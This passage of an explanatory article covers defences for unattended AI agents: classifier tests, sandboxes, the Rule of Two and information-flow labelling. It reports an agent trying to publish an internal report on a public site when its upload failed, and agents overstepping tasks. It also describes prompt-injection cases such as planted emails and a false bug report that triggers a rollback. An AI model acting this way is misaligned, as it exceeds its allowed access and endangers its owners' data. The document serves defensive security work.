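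### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic has since reported results from its work with two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

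Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with Claude Code's permission checks off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it tells us little about how much the classifier helps.

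Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Blocked at 2am

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude learns which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to do the job. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

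When auto mode blocks a single action, a scheduled task usually only has to retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses the run until someone answers a prompt, and at night there may be nobody to answer it. If a job starts at 2am, reaches that limit ten minutes later, and its owner opens her laptop at 8am, the agent waits safely but does no work for nearly six hours. The owner then has to judge a command that the agent proposed when the system may have been in a different state. If she has several jobs waiting, she may approve them as quickly as people approve prompts in a live session.

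False alarms are likely to come together, since Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Three in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but a task that needs an unfamiliar server may stop every night until someone adds the server to the trusted list.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means refusing the action without waiting for an answer. Claude Code does this when it runs from the command line without an interactive session. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once the run reached the limit on blocked actions. By November, it refused the blocked action and let Claude continue.

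The newer behaviour gets more work done, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with three attempts and 98% with 20. Real attempts are probably less independent, but the newer behaviour removes the old limit on their number.

In a terminal session in auto mode, when Claude Code recognises that a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, it asks the user and refuses the command if there is no answer within two minutes. It also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a decision.

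For most overnight jobs, failing closed is better than waiting if the rest of the work makes sense without the blocked step. A job that skips one of ten reports is still useful, but one that changes a database and then fails to update the program that reads it should stop altogether, because it may leave the company worse off than if it had never started.

### Codex refuses, and OpenClaw lets it through

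Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs scheduled jobs. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Automations* described these jobs as running without approval prompts unless the organisation forbids that. The main protection is a sandbox. If the user limits Codex to its workspace, any attempt to change files elsewhere or use the network fails, except for commands the user has allowed in advance. If the user gives Codex full access, the job can do both without asking, and OpenAI warns of elevated risk.

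OpenAI has its own approval classifier, Auto-review, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the classifier has nothing to review when approval prompts are off, so a scheduled job normally runs without it. When it does run, the classifier receives the results of tool calls as well as the user's messages, which helps it judge where a detail came from but also exposes it to planted text. It ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

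The test results for Auto-review also come from its developer, OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. The tests differ, so this figure can't be compared with Claude Code's 17% miss rate. The paper also gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the rest and refused seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Almost all the work needed no approval, which is why a strict sandbox is practical for an overnight job.

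OpenClaw can use Codex to run its agents' turns. For local sessions, it keeps its usual default of full access without approvals because, according to OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes*, heartbeats and other unattended turns would otherwise stall on prompts that nobody will answer.

| Set-up | An action outside the normal limits | After repeated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code scheduled task in the cloud | The classifier decides | The run waits for a person |
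| Claude Code in auto mode from the command line, with nobody to ask | The classifier decides | The action fails and the run continues |
| Codex scheduled job limited to its workspace | It fails unless a rule allows it | No limit on failed attempts described |
| Codex scheduled job with full access | It goes ahead | Does not apply |
| OpenClaw's default for local Codex sessions | It goes ahead | Does not apply |

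OpenClaw allows an action when nobody is there to answer the prompt, since the prompt is then useless, but it should refuse the action instead. Codex's workspace limit is the most predictable of these arrangements because planted text can't change what the sandbox blocks. It is also the least flexible, since it blocks harmless downloads along with theft. Claude Code's classifier can tell the two apart most of the time, and Claude Code also puts network limits on scheduled tasks.

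### What a watching person adds

The tester study is a good argument for replacing a person who only clicks "approve", but people also give the agent information and interrupt it. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was stopping a dangerous action, although a correction may have that effect. For example, a developer may know that the team started using a database called "test" for real customers last week, which neither the agent nor the classifier could infer from the name.

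When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of those stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In auto mode, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working without such questions, so an unattended agent makes more of these choices itself, including some that its owner would have made differently.

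A person who is present can also take responsibility for a mistake promptly by undoing it, warning the colleagues it affects and deciding whether to continue. The owner of a scheduled task is still responsible for it, but may learn of a mistake only after others have relied on the result.

The objection is therefore a reason not to ask people to approve every command, but it doesn't justify giving unattended agents the same freedom as watched ones. Owners can still do some of the checking while they are awake. OpenAI recommends testing a job's prompt in a live session first and reviewing the first few results. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, and an overnight job can prepare such a change and leave it for review in the morning.

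## Limits that tighten with untrusted input: the Rule of Two and information-flow control

Auto mode's classifier can stop a harmful action only if it recognises the harm, and it misses some. Software can instead take abilities away from any agent that reads strangers' text, so that even a fully hijacked agent can do little damage, whether or not a model detects the attack.

### Two abilities out of three

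The simplest such limit is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta advises that an agent have at most two of three abilities in any one session: processing text it can't trust, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously but under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

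Stealing data through prompt injection takes all three abilities, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, access private data and send that data out. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In GitLost, text in a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments.

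Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers' emails overnight. It reads the mail, looks up orders in the customer database and sends replies. One email contains a planted instruction to send back other customers' addresses, and removing any one of those three abilities would prevent the theft.

| Ability removed | What the agent can still do overnight | What the shop loses | What a planted instruction could still do |
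|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' mail | Answer approved senders, such as suppliers | Nearly all customers wait until morning | Little, unless an approved sender forwards it or loses control of their account |
| Access to the database | Answer general questions from public help pages | Nobody can find out where a parcel is | Send false or abusive replies in the shop's name |
| Sending replies | Look up orders and leave drafts for staff | Customers get no answer overnight | Put false statements in a draft |

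The last option probably suits most shops, since the agent still does most of the work. A shop could also keep automatic replies and have software restrict each lookup to the sender's own orders. That breaks the rule, but it leaves little to steal if the mail system can verify who sent the email.

Meta lets an agent swap abilities during a session if the swap doesn't allow an attacker to complete an attack. For example, the agent could browse the web first and open internal systems only after software has turned off the agent's ability to communicate.

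### Harm with only two

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces Meta's diagram, which labels every combination of two abilities "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent with no access to private data can still send phishing messages if a stranger's text hijacks it.

An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about sales. An agent trying to be helpful might give Marco the figures.

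It can also be hard to tell which abilities an agent has. Cline's triage agent had no publishing credentials, but it could reach them through a shared cache.

Meta concedes part of this objection. It says the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection such as misinformation. It also says developers should still give agents as little access as possible. Meta does not appear to have revised the rule since.

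Meta also admits that the rule fits badly with background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is studying whether other agents could supervise instead. Until they can do so reliably, an overnight job that needs all three abilities should hold its last step until a person can approve it in the morning.

Splitting the work between agents can hide a violation. If one agent summarises the shop's mail and another uses the summary to look up orders and send replies, neither seems to have all three abilities, but the second still receives strangers' text indirectly. A session that reads the previous night's notes also receives such text indirectly. To apply the rule, the shop has to know where text originally came from as well as which agent sent it.

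### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, keeps track of this. Software labels each piece of data when it enters the system, works out a label for everything derived from it, and checks the label before each tool call. If trusted data has the label 1 and untrusted data has the label 0, then a result based on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets

label(result) = min(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₙ))

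One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted. If a tool requires trusted input, the software refuses the call.

Labels for private data follow a similar rule. Only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's, only Alex may read an answer based on both. The agent therefore can't send that answer to Marco without approval.

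The false bug report that led a deployment bot to restore an insecure version shows why labels have to survive every relay.

| Step | What the agent has read | Label under the rule | Label if each bot trusts its approved contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage bot sends a warning | The public report and its owner's instructions | Untrusted | Trusted on arrival |
| The planning bot orders a rollback | The warning and the staff's task list | Untrusted | Trusted |
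| The deployment bot calls the rollback tool | The order and its owner's instructions | Untrusted, so the software refuses | Trusted, so the rollback goes ahead |

The software can apply this rule without judging whether the report is true. But if a single relay drops the label, or records only the latest sender as OpenClaw's provenance label does, the rollback can go ahead. The rule would also block a rollback based on a genuine public report until a person vouched for it.

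The planning bot's order may contain none of the stranger's words, so software that looks for copied text would miss the connection. Software also cannot reliably tell which inputs a model relied on. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore label a model's response according to everything the model received, even if the model ignored most of it.

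Saved notes need labels too, or an agent will later trust its own record of what a stranger told it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that traces influence through rewritten text, decisions and memory across sessions. In the paper's 400 test scenarios, it did this substantially better than FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it could help explain a bad overnight run afterward but not stop it.

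When agents and tools come from different makers, every program in the chain has to pass the labels on. Microsoft has proposed carrying them in the metadata of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Older software can ignore that metadata and still work, which helps adoption, but the labels may be lost when data passes through it.

### When everything becomes untrusted

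A label stays lowered unless someone deliberately raises it. An agent that reads a single email from a stranger at the start of a session is therefore restricted until the session ends, and so is any agent that receives text from it. Researchers call this spread "label creep".

The newest study of label creep in teams of agents is *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026). They simulated agents without a language model and counted how many tool calls introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had received some. Labels for sensitive data spread the same way as labels for untrusted text.

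When agents had to send information through others, the intermediaries also picked up the labels. In teams of five agents, on tasks with 20 tool calls of which four were sensitive, routing everything through a central coordinator affected about 5 percentage points more calls than direct contact. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also helped, but if every agent can contact every other, going from five agents to 20 raises the number of two-way links to monitor from 10 to 190.

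These results can be reconciled with the advice to cut links between agents if agents that must share text do so directly and the rest have no contact. Even with the ideal connections for each task, many calls carried the label. The simulation doesn't show how many real tasks would fail as a result, since some tools can safely accept labelled data.

Another remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced a result and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline*, also from November 2026, takes this approach. It reports that a policy using the reduced labels still blocked all 34 attack calls in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks and injection attacks. With so few calls, the true miss rate could be as high as 8%. If the estimate wrongly drops a label, a harmful call can get through, so this method gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

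### Planning without reading the email

An agent can also avoid label creep by never showing untrusted text to the model that chooses its actions. In the design Willison proposed in 2023, that model does the planning and has the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea in CaMeL, published in 2025. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. For the support-mail agent, the program might find the sender's order, have the quarantined model write a reply, and save the draft. A planted instruction could change the wording of the reply but couldn't add a step that exports the customer list.

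*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's main limitation is that its plan can't depend on what the agent finds along the way, so it can't plan for a request like "do whatever the email asks."

FIDES is more flexible. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading it. The planning model can also have the quarantined model examine the text, or it can read the text itself, which tightens its limits for the rest of the session.

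The planning model can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. If the question is whether an email asks for a meeting, a hijacked quarantined model can give the wrong answer, but it can't pass on an instruction. A policy can therefore let the agent act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text.

If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text can't lead the agent to take an action reserved for trusted requests. Its guarantee for private data is narrower, because it controls only where the data itself goes. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data. Preventing that would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent had read anything private.

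Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach of the policy.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages weight the four types of work equally.

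| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Hiding text from the planner let the agent complete some of the tasks it had lost, but the remaining loss was still large. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others failed because GPT-4o confused the variable names. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. These figures can't be compared directly with CaMeL's, since the results depend on the model and on what each policy allows.

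### How much gets done with nobody to ask

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison overstates how much labels hurt performance. The ordinary agent completes more tasks only because it never has to ask permission, and many products require a person's approval for any action with consequences. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without needing approval, which is the most useful measure for an unattended run.

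| Agent, using the model o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, which asks only when a call breaks the policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, their new agent | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more. The argument is less persuasive for a company that already lets its agents act without approval, because with labels those agents would finish fewer tasks, though the company would gain protection against prompt injection.

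Prudentia is built on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid calls that software will refuse. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which raises the document's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. An owner could do this before leaving an agent to work overnight, but if she endorses an email without reading it carefully, she also approves any instructions hidden in it.

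Another successor, *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), requires an agent to write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject many forbidden actions before the program runs. Any helper agent has the same limits as its parent or stricter ones, so an agent can't escape its restrictions by delegating. The paper reports that its system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

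CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally need to see each new screen before deciding what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes instructions in advance for every situation it predicts. On a test of computer use, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers can still use a misleading screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan, such as one that leads to a malicious website.

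### First deployments

Developers can already use some of these methods. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can set the software to block a call that breaks a policy or to ask a person.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a simpler filter. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that software rates issues, comments and code by their authors' relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted them. The agent never sees anything rated below the workflow's minimum. A workflow can therefore limit a code-review agent to work already merged into the project. A triage agent needs a lower minimum because it has to read what outsiders write.

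GitHub Next tracks private data but doesn't yet stop an agent from copying it into a public place. The filter alone would not prevent a leak like GitLost if the malicious text met the filter's minimum.

### Correct rules, bad results

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. In Microsoft's release, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would prefer that default.

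GitHub's filter raises the rating of anything written by a bot on its trusted list. If such a bot quotes a stranger's bug report, the quotation apparently gets the bot's rating, which is the relay problem again. Comments from a maintainer's stolen account also keep their high rating. Maintainers can have the filter treat an emoji reaction as an endorsement, so a maintainer who gives a thumbs-up to a useful report may also endorse an instruction in it that they didn't notice.

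An overly strict policy can cause errors of its own. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that an agent blocked from getting the information it needs may invent an answer. An owner reading an overnight report should therefore be able to see which calls the software refused.

Labels also don't stop false text from reaching a person who acts on it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can trick the quarantined model into writing a misleading summary. The shop's agent might leave a draft saying that a customer is owed a refund, and an employee might send it and pay. If the label were shown beside the draft, the employee could at least see that the claim came from the customer.

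Finally, a trusted person can give a bad instruction. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If the shop's owner tells the agent to refund anyone who reports a lost parcel, a dishonest customer can get a refund by falsely reporting one. Under a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, the agent can pay that refund without breaking any rule.
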